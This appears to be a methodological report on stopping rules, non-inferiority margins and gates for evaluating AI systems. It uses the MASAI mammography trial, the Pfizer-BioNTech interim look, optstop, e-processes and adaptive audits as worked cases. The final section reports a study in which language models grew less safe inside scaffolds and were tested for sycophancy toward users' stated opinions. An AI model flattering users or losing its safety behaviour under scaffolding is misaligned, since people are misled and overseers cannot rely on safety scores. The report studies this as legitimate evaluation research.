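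At the end, the team counts 50 false alarms without help and 52 with it. The difference is 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 3.3. The upper limit is below 5, so the claim passes. Its one-sided p-value is 0.001, which the team used when it tested its claims in order. If the team had tested only 63 tasks per arm and counted five false alarms in each, the difference would have been zero, but the claim would have failed because the confidence interval would have run from about −9 to 9 points.

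A relative margin of 20%, as in MASAI, would allow an increase of only 1.6 points. The team would then need about 6,000 tasks per arm to have 90% power. The margin has to reflect how much harm false alarms do, though the team may be tempted to choose 5 points because it can run only 630 tasks. If that harm justifies only 1.6 points, the team needs more tasks or has to admit that Stage B cannot answer the question. A margin of 5 points also looks reasonable only next to a gain of about 8 points. If people caught just 2 more faults per 100 tasks, the gain would not justify 5 more false alarms.

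MASAI set no non-inferiority margin for false positives. Hernström and colleagues counted 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group, a ratio of 1.01, and concluded that AI did not increase them. The confidence interval, from 0.91 to 1.11, rules out an increase of more than 11%, but the p-value of 0.92 does not support their conclusion. The evidence that AI did not increase recalls is weaker, because the ratio was 1.08 and its confidence interval reached 1.17.

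Running a trial carelessly can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised AI use by the control group as a threat to such trials. If people in the unaided arm of Stage B secretly used another AI tool, the two arms would become more alike. That would make it harder to show that the AI reviewer helps people catch faults, but easier to show that it does not add false alarms. In MASAI, fewer than 1% of women received the other group's type of reading, so this can hardly have affected the result.

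### What the floor of 3 per 1,000 could detect

The floor was 40% below the expected detection rate. The table compares this floor with two rules that use the control group. It shows the chance that each rule would stop the trial, for a trial with 40,000 women in each group and a control rate of 5 cancers per 1,000.

| True detection rate with AI, per 1,000 | Stop if the AI group's rate is 3 or lower | Stop if AI detection is significantly lower than control | Stop unless the data rule out a 20% loss |
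|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | Almost 0 | 2.5% | 39% |
| 4.5 | Almost 0 | 18% | 79% |
| 4.0 | Under 0.1% | 56% | 97.5% |
| 3.5 | 5% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 3.0 | 52% | 99% | Over 99% |

An AI system that made radiologists miss one in five of the cancers they would normally detect would almost certainly have passed the floor. Only a gross failure, such as a faulty installation that gave most cancers a low score, would have pushed detection below it. The floor also could not protect against failures limited to one type of cancer. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, made up 15% of the cancers in the control group. If radiologists using AI had missed all of them, detection would have fallen only from 5 to about 4.2 per 1,000. In the full trial, radiologists using AI detected 31 such cancers, compared with 40 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to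 chance.

The floor was also inconsistent with the final margin. A fall from 5 to 3 per 1,000 means radiologists miss 2 more cancers per 1,000 women. If only one in five of these appeared before the next screening, there would be 0.4 more interval cancers per 1,000, which is more than the 0.35 the margin allowed. No interim rule could have matched the margin exactly, because the standard error of the difference in detection was about 0.5 per 1,000. But 80,000 women were enough to detect a loss of 1 per 1,000 more often than not.

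As further safeguards, the investigators monitored the overall recall rate throughout, because a fall could mean that radiologists were missing cancers, and they could have stopped the trial at a detection rate of 4 even though the rule did not require it. But a gate should not depend on such judgement. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, recommend setting the threshold at each gate according to the clinical risk of the application. For MASAI, a rule based on a significant fall in the detection rate relative to the control group would have been better. It would rarely have stopped a good system, and the women who continued would still have been in a monitored trial. The stricter rule in the last column would be more appropriate for a decision to drop the second reader nationwide.

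The safety analysis also came late. If enrolment was steady, about 90,000 women had joined by the time the investigators had their preliminary count. Stopping then would have spared only about 8,000 women from AI-supported screening. An additional analysis after 20,000 or 40,000 women had joined, with a stopping boundary for harm, would have protected more women if the AI system had failed badly.

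### Detection as a substitute for interval cancers

Cancer detection was a surrogate outcome in MASAI, like the extra heartbeats in CAST, but in MASAI the slower outcome, interval cancers, did not contradict it. Radiologists with AI support detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by 0.21 per 1,000. Even at the favourable end of its confidence interval, the fall was only about half the rise in detection.

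Several things could explain the gap. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared only at the next screening, so finding them earlier may help patients without affecting the interval cancer rate. Others might never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. Some interval cancers are also impossible for any reader to find at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% had shown no sign of cancer.

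Earlier screening technologies gave reason for caution. Lång and colleagues note that tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, detects more cancers but has not convincingly reduced interval cancers. They also cite a study of older computer-aided detection in which in situ cancers rose by 34% with no matching rise in invasive cancers.

The difference in sensitivity between the trial's two groups mostly reflects the same rise in detection, so it adds little separate evidence of benefit. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that radiologists found at screening, counting interval cancers as missed. It was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

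Some trials use the quick measure, cancer detection, as their main outcome. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI was non-inferior for cancer detection, with a ratio of 1.04 (1.00 to 1.09). The confidence interval is much narrower than MASAI's, partly because the investigators compared both methods on the same women. But a result on detection alone doesn't show what happens to interval cancers.

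A quick measure is more useful for stopping an experiment than for approving wider use. If radiologists miss far more cancers at screening, some of those cancers will appear later, so a large fall in detection is a good reason to stop. A rise in detection is much weaker evidence that interval cancers will fall. In MASAI, passing the interim gate only allowed the randomised trial to continue, and the detection results justified that. In the same report, Lång and colleagues went further and suggested that screening programmes could consider adopting the system to relieve staff shortages. They suggested this before the final result was known, though it turned out to be favourable.

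In Stage B, a clear fall in the share of faults that people catch should likewise stop the experiment. A rise can justify a small Stage C, but not general use of the AI reviewer. The team should decide beforehand how long it will follow live tasks and what increase in harm would make it withdraw the reviewer.

An AI system may be out of date by the time a slow outcome is known. MASAI's final result came more than three years after its safety analysis, and the trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara throughout. The investigators plan to store the mammograms so that they can test newer versions against the known outcomes. The Stage B team could likewise keep its graded tasks and use them to check quickly whether a new AI reviewer still flags the same faults, but it would need new human reviewers to find out whether people act on the flags.

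## Early stopping in AI evaluations: optstop and adaptive audits

Unlike MASAI's count of interval cancers, many AI evaluations produce results within hours, and a program can check after each result whether to continue. Stopping early can still save a lot of money, because one run of a long agent task may cost hundreds of dollars. Two methods from 2026 automate the decision. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built optstop, a software package that ends an evaluation once it has measured a success rate precisely enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) introduces audits that end once there is strong evidence either that a system has a weakness or that the auditor's search will not find one.

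### Stopping when an estimate is precise

In a typical evaluation, a model attempts each of a set of tasks several times, because its answers vary from run to run. Evaluators usually fix both numbers in advance. With optstop, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes, they set a target for precision instead. The package repeatedly calculates a credible interval for the success rate, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and some prior assumptions. It stops when either of two conditions holds:

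- **Precision:** the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, 5 percentage points by default.
- **Stabilisation:** the interval has almost stopped shrinking. The package fits a straight line to the most recent widths and checks that its slope is close to zero and not getting steeper.

The package applies these rules to single tasks, where it can skip further repeats, and to whole groups of tasks, where it can skip the rest of the group.

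A run of failures soon produces a narrow interval near zero, even if the model would have succeeded on the next attempt. For a dangerous capability, that one success may be what the evaluators are looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, and requires a slope five times flatter. With the default target, the interval must be narrower than 1 percentage point before multiplication.

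Pilditch tested the package in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 tasks with ten runs each. The package ran in "shadow mode", completing all 2,000 or so runs and recording where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping points differed from the full scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

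These savings are large partly because the baseline ran each task ten times, and running each task once would have saved 90%. Pilditch also found that simple averages after the same number of runs, in random order, came about as close to the full score. The package is mainly useful for showing evaluators when they have enough data, which they would not otherwise know. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends that cautious users try it first on finished evaluations, then in shadow mode, and only then let it stop live runs.

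### The safeguard for rare successes

None of the nine settings tested the safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of 0.65%. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%.

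However, that experiment applied the safeguard whenever the estimated rate was below 10%, rather than the default 1%. With the default, an estimate of 2.7% after 120 runs would probably not have activated it, and the package would have stopped just as early. Evaluators looking for rare events should raise this threshold or require a minimum number of runs.

A simplified version of Stage A shows the same problem. Suppose the team estimates the AI reviewer's miss rate with a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely at the start. After 68 tasks without a miss, the 97% interval runs from zero to just under 5%, which is narrow enough to stop. The estimated rate is then 1.4%, too high to activate the safeguard. A reviewer that misses 2% of severe faults would complete 68 tasks without a miss about a quarter of the time.

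Stopping there wouldn't open the gate, because the interval still includes miss rates far above 1%. The rule only ends the measurement, and the team still has to compare the interval with the limit. The safeguard also depends on which outcome the team records as a success. If a caught fault counts as a success, a good reviewer scores near 100% and the safeguard never applies, so the team has to record misses as successes instead.

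The stabilisation rule has had even less testing. Pilditch confirmed that it works with a slope threshold 100 times looser than the default, but with the default it would not have stopped any of the nine evaluations. It also makes a poor gate, since an interval can be barely shrinking while it still includes both safe and unsafe rates.

### Repeated runs of the same task

In another simulation, Pilditch found that optstop's model produced 94% intervals that contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to limited data and an indirect way of estimating the rate for the whole population of tasks. Judging by the formulas, a more specific cause is that the interval describes the average success rate on the tasks tested and leaves out the uncertainty about which tasks were chosen. In the simulation, differences between tasks contributed as much to the error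 as variation between runs, so a 94% interval that allows only for variation between runs would contain the true rate about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found.

A gate usually concerns tasks that nobody has run yet, so this omission matters. Running the same tasks again doesn't fix it. If an agent fails a task once, it will often fail it the next time for the same reason. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike repeated runs are. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), it is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. As *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains, $n$ tasks with $m$ runs each are worth about

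$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs.

Suppose the Stage B team has only 126 different tasks for each arm and uses each of them five times. With a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 3, so the 630 runs carry as much information as 210 independent runs, the number the original plan has at its first look. The chance of detecting a gain of 8 points falls from 90% to about 46%. If the team analyses the runs as though they were independent, it won't notice the loss of information, and its false-positive rate will be about 13% instead of the intended 2.5%. Testing at 1.96 at all three looks would raise the rate much less.

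A correlation of 0.5 is low compared with recent measurements. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. At those values, the 630 runs would be worth between 188 and 131 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. More repeats barely help, because repeated runs of one task can never be worth more than $1/\rho$ independent runs. With a correlation of 0.5, 126 tasks are worth at most 252 independent runs.

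Variations on the same task cause the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to test prompts written from a small number of templates. If the Stage A team makes its 299 tasks from thirty originals, and results on tasks from the same original have a correlation of only 0.1, the 299 tasks carry about as much information as 157 independent ones. A clean result would then rule out miss rates above about 1.9%, not 1%. These figures are approximate because the formula corrects a variance and doesn't strictly apply to a count of zero.

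Repeats are still useful for measuring how reliably a system handles these particular tasks. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models, distinguishes the average over a fixed pool of tasks from the average over the population they came from. Its margin for the difference depends only on the size of the pool. With half of a 5% error allowance assigned to this margin, a pool of 200 tasks adds about 10 points to each side of the interval, even after the evaluators have run every task. Reducing this to 2.5 points would take about 3,500 tasks. The margin may be wider than necessary because it comes from a conservative inequality, but no stopping rule can remove the need for more tasks.

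### E-processes and the threshold of 20

A narrow interval doesn't limit how often a team wrongly opens a gate. An e-process does, even if the team checks it after every task and stops whenever it likes. It is a running measure of the evidence against a null hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never falls below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the experimenter stops:

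$$\mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \le 1 \quad \text{for every stopping time } \tau$$

A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the results so far.

$E_t$ is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null is true, none of the bets is favourable, so the gambler cannot make a profit on average, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop betting. Reaching twenty dollars is therefore unlikely under the null, and counts as strong evidence against it.

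The exact limit comes from Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician who published it in 1939. Suppose the team stops the first time $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or at the end of the experiment if it never does. In the cases where it gets there, $E_\tau$ is at least $1/\alpha$, and in the others it is at least zero. Its expected value is therefore at least $1/\alpha$ times the chance of getting there:

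$$1 \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[E_\tau] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\!\left(E_t \text{ ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ shows that the test rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. The threshold is 20 for an alpha of 5% and 40 for the 2.5% of Stage B. This bound holds regardless of the number and timing of the looks, so the team needs no alpha-spending function.

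### A version of Stage A that can survive a miss

The simplest e-process is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under two hypotheses. In Stage A, the null hypothesis is a miss rate of 1% or more. Suppose the team hopes for a rate of 0.1%. After $c$ caught faults and $x$ misses, the ratio is

$$E_t = \left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{c}\left(\frac{0.001}{0.01}\right)^{x}$$

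Each caught fault raises the ratio by about 0.9%, and each miss divides it by ten. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, the expected factor per task is $0.99 \times \frac{0.999}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.1$, which equals 1. The expected factor is below 1 for higher miss rates, so the ratio is an e-process for the whole null hypothesis that the miss rate is at least 1%.

The team passes the reviewer as soon as the ratio reaches 20. The table shows when this happens and the chance that a reviewer has passed by then.

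| Misses so far | Tasks needed to pass | Passed by then, if it misses 0.1% | Passed by then, if it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 332 | 72% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 587 | 90% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 842 | 96% | 4.8% |

Under the original rule of 299 clean tasks, a reviewer that misses one fault in a thousand passes only 74% of the time. Here the team can continue after a miss, and the chance of wrongly passing a reviewer at the limit stays below 5%. The original rule is the special case in which the team bets on a reviewer that never misses. Each caught fault then multiplies the ratio by $1/0.99$, so the ratio reaches 20 after 299 tasks, but a single miss reduces it to zero permanently.

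The team has to choose its rule before the first task. If it planned to stop at 299 and switched to the e-process only after seeing a miss, a reviewer at the limit would pass nearly 6% of the time. A fixed plan could also allow one miss. With 473 tasks, the false-pass rate would then be just under 5%, and the good reviewer would pass 92% of the time. The e-process needs up to 587 tasks to give the good reviewer a similar chance of passing, though only about 400 on average. For Stage A, where a program scores each task immediately, the e-process looks like the better choice if the team isn't sure how many tasks it can produce.

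In 1945, Abraham Wald published a similar test for factory quality control that also has a lower boundary, at which the experimenter gives up. If the Stage A team accepted a 10% risk of failing the good reviewer, it would give up under Wald's rule after two misses within about 260 tasks. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the e-process test is Wald's test without the lower boundary, and that tests of this kind are formally equivalent to methods already used in adaptive clinical trials.

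Repeated runs can invalidate the guarantee. If the team runs each task five times and multiplies the ratio for every run, 67 tasks are enough for the product to reach 20. A reviewer that always misses the same 1% of tasks and always catches the others would then pass about half the time. Shuffling the runs doesn't remove the dependence between runs of the same task, which is why *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) places its bets on independent blocks of data. In Stage A, this means one bet per task, or one per original task if the tasks are variations.

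### The cost in power at the Stage B gate

An e-process protects against any number of looks, including looks the team never takes. The table shows the trade-off in Stage B. The e-process is a likelihood ratio whose alternative hypothesis is a gain of exactly 8 points, with the usual normal approximation.

| Stopping rule | Chance of a false success | Chance of confirming a gain of 8 points with 630 tasks per arm |
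|---|---|---|
| One analysis at the end | 2.5% | 90% |
| O'Brien-Fleming, three looks | 2.5% | 89.5% |
| Pocock, three looks | 2.5% | 85% |
| E-process, three looks | At most 2.5% | 71% |
| E-process, checked after every pair of tasks | At most 2.5% | 80% |
| optstop's default precision rule | No limit | Does not stop by task 630 |

The precision rule is a poor fit for Stage B. Measuring each arm's catch rate to within 2.5 points either way would take about 1,300 tasks with help and 1,600 without, more than twice as many as planned. Under this rule, the team would keep collecting data long after a large gain was obvious. The rule is more useful before the experiment, for estimating the 70% catch rate that the team uses to set its sample size.

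In simulated two-arm trials with 20 planned looks, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, found a similar gap between group sequential boundaries, with 86.1% power, and an e-process, with 72.3%. The order reversed under continuous monitoring. With constant checking and no limit on the number of tasks, the e-process in the table would need about 440 tasks per arm on average to confirm a gain of 8 points, fewer than the 505 for O'Brien-Fleming. If there were no gain, it would almost always run until somebody stopped it.

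Sokolova and Sokolov also tested a Bayesian rule that declares success once the probability of a benefit exceeds 97.5%. With 20 looks at the data, it gave a false positive 13.5% of the time. This qualifies Pilditch's argument for optstop that Bayesian conclusions stay valid whatever rule ended data collection. They stay valid as statements of belief for someone who accepts the prior, but they don't limit the false positive rate. A rule based on interval width does less damage than one based on success, because it doesn't require a favourable result. Near 0% or 100%, the two rules are hard to distinguish, because a run without misses also narrows the interval.

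How much power is lost depends heavily on how the team sets up the bet. If the AI reviewer's true gain is 4 points, half of what the Stage B bet assumes, the evidence doesn't grow on average. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that an e-process can be valid and have no power. In an example from *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026), an e-process had 44% power, compared with 90% for a single final analysis. By the approximation used for the table, a bet on the true effect would have had about 80% power, so most of the loss came from the bet rather than from the freedom to stop.

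Holmes and Walker propose an alternative that loses almost no power. At each look, the team calculates the conditional power, assuming no further effect, as the beta-blocker trial's committee did, and stops if it is high enough. A stricter final test and a simulated threshold keep the total type I error within alpha. In their example, the method had 91% power with a maximum sample about 2% larger. Unlike an e-process, it needs a planned end, so a team can't use it to justify adding tasks afterwards.

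Stage B has a planned end and slow, expensive human reviews, so group sequential boundaries remain the best choice there. They can also work for cheap automated tests. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) used Pocock's method to evaluate 206 models that process images and text. Stopping when the adjusted interval narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. Evaluators can therefore stop once an estimate is precise enough and still have an error guarantee, as long as their intervals account for repeated looks at the data. But this version assumes independent observations and a fixed number of looks.

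*CELEUS* builds its intervals from e-processes, which gives a similar guarantee that holds at any time. It also chooses the most informative tasks to grade next, and reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded tasks than other methods. However, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that picking tasks at random sometimes beat more elaborate rules, partly because predictions about which tasks would be informative were wrong.

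Evaluators also need more tasks for every separate guarantee they want. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, compared one interval for an overall average with an interval built by averaging separate intervals for each group of tasks. With $J$ equally important groups, the averaged interval is at least $\sqrt{J}$ times as wide. If the Stage B team wanted to monitor four kinds of fault separately and still judge the overall result from those intervals, it would need at least four times as many tasks for the same precision.

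### Audits that look for a weakness

An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness, such as missing most of the rare security holes in Stage B. Auditors therefore often use earlier results to choose each test case, and test further where the system seems weak. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate average performance, and ordinary statistical tests don't account for how they were chosen.

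Zhou and colleagues solve this by testing two opposed null hypotheses:

- **The model's null hypothesis:** the system reaches a required score in every group of cases that makes up at least a stated share of use, 5% in their experiments.
- **The auditor's null hypothesis:** within a set budget of cases, the auditor's search settles on a group where the system falls short.

Rejecting the model's null means the audit has found a weakness, and rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed. The two nulls can't both be true, so each test can use the full alpha of 5%. The auditor may choose any group for the next case, because an e-process stays valid even when each bet depends on earlier results.

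Suppose the required catch rate in every group is 70%, and an auditor suspects that people with the AI reviewer catch only 40% of the security holes. If the auditor uses a likelihood ratio to compare 40% with 70%, each miss doubles the ratio and each catch multiplies it by 4/7. Six misses and two catches bring the ratio to 20.9, which is enough to reject the null hypothesis that the model meets the requirement after only eight tasks. If the catch rate really is 40%, the audit needs fewer than 20 such tasks on average. But if the auditor had picked tasks at random and the overall catch rate was 78%, the ratio would have shrunk.

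This let Zhou and colleagues sometimes reach conclusions with as few as 20 observations. Using 448 difficult science questions, they simulated systems that were weak in chemistry and set the required accuracy at 85%. An auditor given the weak subject in advance needed only 15 to 25 questions to establish the weakness. Auditors that had to find it during the audit generally needed more, but did much better than those with a fixed sampling plan.

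The researchers also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories of information. With a required score of 83%, their best method shifted its testing toward the weak categories and found the failure faster than the other methods that had no prior knowledge.

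Passing an audit takes longer than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can do better than chance before the budget runs out, because the auditor might still find a weakness. The main experiments had a budget of 40 cases. If the required accuracy is 85%, the system must then give at least 19 correct answers in a row, so passing takes at least 59 cases. The fastest conclusions, after about 20 cases, were therefore findings of weakness.

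A pass is also weak evidence if the search was poor. In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. These passes were statistically correct because the test measured only whether those auditors would find the weakness, and they would not have. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass becomes evidence about the whole system only as the budget grows, and only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists. The audit's own results cannot confirm this second condition.

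At the gate to Stage C, a failed audit should therefore stop the experiment, but a pass should not be enough to proceed. Otherwise a company would benefit from hiring a weak auditor, just as it would benefit from a small sample if "safe" were the null hypothesis. The team could first measure the auditor's strength by building versions of the AI reviewer that each ignore one kind of fault, and checking how often the auditor finds the gap within its budget. If it finds all of 20 such gaps, the one-sided 95% interval for its success rate has a lower bound of 86%. That figure applies only to weaknesses similar to those the team planted.

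## Changing the plan midway: the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial and a study of six language models

Stopping boundaries and adaptive audits allow for changes that the experimenters foresaw. When experimenters make an unforeseen change, readers have to judge whether the results prompted it. Pfizer and BioNTech made such a change to their Covid-19 vaccine trial days before its first result.

The trial began enrolling in July 2020 and had 43,538 participants by November, half of them on placebo. An independent committee was to take interim looks at the data after 32, 62, 92 and 120 confirmed cases of Covid-19, and the trial was to end after 164. In late October the companies dropped the look at 32 cases. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the first result on 9 November, the day after the committee had met. By then the trial had 94 cases, and the vaccine's efficacy was above 90%.

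### The trial's success rule

Vaccine efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine lowers the rate of illness. According to Pfizer and BioNTech's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document* (2020), the trial could succeed at an interim look if there was a more than 99.5% probability that the true efficacy exceeded 30%. The required probability was lower at the final analysis, at 98.6%. The committee could also recommend stopping for futility at either of the first two looks if the predicted chance of final success fell below 5%.

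These are Bayesian probabilities, but the companies had set the thresholds high enough to keep the type I error at 2.5%.

The calculation needs only the number of cases in each group. If the groups are equally large and the investigators follow them for equally long, the expected share of cases in the vaccine group is

$$\theta = \frac{1-\text{VE}}{2-\text{VE}}$$

where VE is the efficacy. An efficacy of 30% gives a share of 0.412. The prior for $\theta$ was a beta distribution with parameters 0.700102 and 1, which has its mean at 0.412 and carries about as much weight as 1.7 cases. If $x$ of the first $n$ cases are in the vaccine group, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters $0.700102 + x$ and $1 + n - x$. The vaccine passes an interim look if more than 99.5% of that distribution lies below 0.412.

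| Cases so far | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Lowest efficacy that passes | Chance that a vaccine with 70% efficacy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 37% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 65% |
| 94 | 26 | 61.8% | 88% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% | Over 99% |

A vaccine with only 30% efficacy would rarely have passed the look at 32 cases (about 0.6% of the time). But a bare pass, with 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group, would have been consistent with a true efficacy anywhere from about 43% to 92%, which is a poor basis for vaccinating millions of healthy people.

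The 76.9% and 52.3% figures match those Science reported for the original plan, so the companies apparently kept the same thresholds when they dropped the look. Removing a look without loosening the other thresholds leaves fewer chances for a false success, so this change could lower the type I error but not raise it.

### Who agreed to the change, and what they knew

Fortune (2020) reported that the early look had been controversial among medical experts. Several other vaccine trials planned to wait for about 50 cases. BioNTech's chief executive, Ugur Sahin, told Science that the company had chosen 32 because it expected the virus to spread slowly. If the vaccine had been very good and the trial had needed months to go from 32 cases to 62, waiting would have led to deaths that the vaccine could have prevented.

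By mid-October the trial was sometimes confirming ten or more cases a day instead of one or two, so the extra 30 cases would take days rather than weeks. The FDA had already strongly recommended a later first look, according to Pfizer's head of vaccine research, and the companies now agreed. They had fewer than 32 confirmed cases when they asked for the change.

However, the trial could have reached 32 cases while the request was pending, and the original protocol would then have required an analysis. The companies therefore told their laboratory to stop testing participants' nasal swabs and store them, which meant that no new cases could be confirmed. A Pfizer executive quoted by Future of Capitalism (2020) said the FDA knew about this. The agency approved the change on 3 November, the day of the US presidential election, and the laboratory resumed testing the next day. The stored and new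 swabs brought the total to 94 cases.

President Trump accused the companies and the FDA of delaying good news until after the election. The journal Science found no evidence of this, and the companies denied it. The delay made little difference to when people could get the vaccine. The FDA wanted two months of safety follow-up for half the participants, so the companies could not apply for authorisation before the third week of November, whatever the first interim analysis showed. They applied on 20 November.

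The companies knew how many cases the trial had, but not how many were in each group. One can infer little about efficacy from the total unless one knows precisely how many people would have fallen ill without a vaccine. The change therefore looks sound, but others should be cautious about copying the pause in testing, because the companies stopped measuring to avoid reaching a gate. An AI team could do the same by leaving finished tasks ungraded. If its members had seen results by arm, they could delay an analysis they expected to go badly for as long as they liked. Someone outside the team should have to approve any pause in grading, and the graders should later grade every task held back.

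In the final analysis, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group had fallen ill. FDA (2020) gives an efficacy of 95.0%, with a 95% credible interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. The agency's document lists the final success threshold as 99.5%, while the companies' document lists it as 98.6%. The vaccine passed both easily, but the discrepancy could have decided the outcome if the result had been close to the threshold.

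### A safety benchmark that did not measure safety

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, had to change the plan for a different reason. Developers usually test a language model's safety by sending it questions directly, but companies often run models inside a scaffold, software that organises the model's work. Gringras tested whether scaffolds change the safety scores of six models. Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses and planned analysis in a public archive.

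The experiment compared direct questions with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers. Gringras gave each model 2,617 questions in all four conditions and had 60,112 scored answers after exclusions.

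One of the registered benchmarks was meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. After data collection had begun, Gringras noticed that its 500 questions were about facts, such as whether the model uses a particular technical mechanism. A wrong answer to such a question may show ignorance, but it is not sycophantic. Gringras filed an addendum that added 500 questions in which a user expresses a strong opinion and the model has to resist agreeing. The old questions became a control to check whether scaffolds disturb answers that have nothing to do with safety. None of the scaffolds significantly lowered the scores on them.

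This was a good reason for a change, because anyone could see the fault by reading the questions, without knowing the scores. Keeping the old data was better than discarding them. The new sycophancy questions do not seem to have produced the main finding. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points overall, but hardly changed it on those questions. Without them, the drop would have been almost 9 points.

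### Small effects and an added model

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Both effects were statistically significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.017. Gringras had also registered an equivalence margin of 2 points in either direction. The 90% confidence intervals, from −1.2 to −0.3 and from −1.4 to −0.3, lie well inside that margin. Equivalence tests commonly use a 90% interval, which corresponds to a 5% test on each side. With this many answers, a test can detect an effect too small to matter, so it is reasonable to conclude that these two scaffolds made little difference on average.

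The statistical significance of the ReAct and multi-agent results depends on a change of plan. Gringras had registered five models and added a sixth, Mistral Large 2, before unblinding the results. Mistral's scores fell by 2.8 points with ReAct and 3.9 with the multi-agent scaffold. Without Mistral, the average effects, weighted by each model's number of answers in the published figures, are only about −0.3 and −0.2 points, which is probably too small to be significant. ReAct's effect also loses significance if Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 is left out instead. The drop under map-reduce remains large whichever of these three models is left out.

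Nothing suggests that Gringras added Mistral to obtain this result. But even a change made blind can alter a conclusion, so readers should be able to see the result under the original plan. Here they can estimate it, because Gringras reports each model separately.

The averages also hide large differences. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Part of the overall drop under map-reduce came from the test itself, because the answer options were usually lost when the model split a multiple-choice question into parts. In a follow-up with 200 questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four of five models but none of it in Llama 4.

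Gringras estimated the reliability of a single safety score averaged over the four benchmarks at 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. A reliability of 0 means that differences in the score are only noise, and 1 means that they are perfectly consistent. Gringras concludes that the estimate is too uncertain for such a score to decide whether a model goes into use. The score could still be reliable, since 0.879 would be very good, but nobody knows whether it is. That uncertainty is reason enough to base a gate on a specific failure, such as a missed fault, instead of a general safety score.

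### What a log of changes should contain

Gringras published a table of deviations from the plan, including a different statistical model for the main analysis, the sixth language model, and a configuration error that halved the planned length limit for answers from scaffolds. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions, but its 600 questions were also in the main dataset. Gringras therefore left out the registered tests and presented its results as purely descriptive.

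This is more openness than most AI evaluations offer, but the table has no dates, so for most entries readers cannot tell from it whether the change came before or after anyone had seen results. An author can also file an addendum in a public archive without anyone's approval, whereas the vaccine companies needed the consent of a regulator that had no stake in the outcome.

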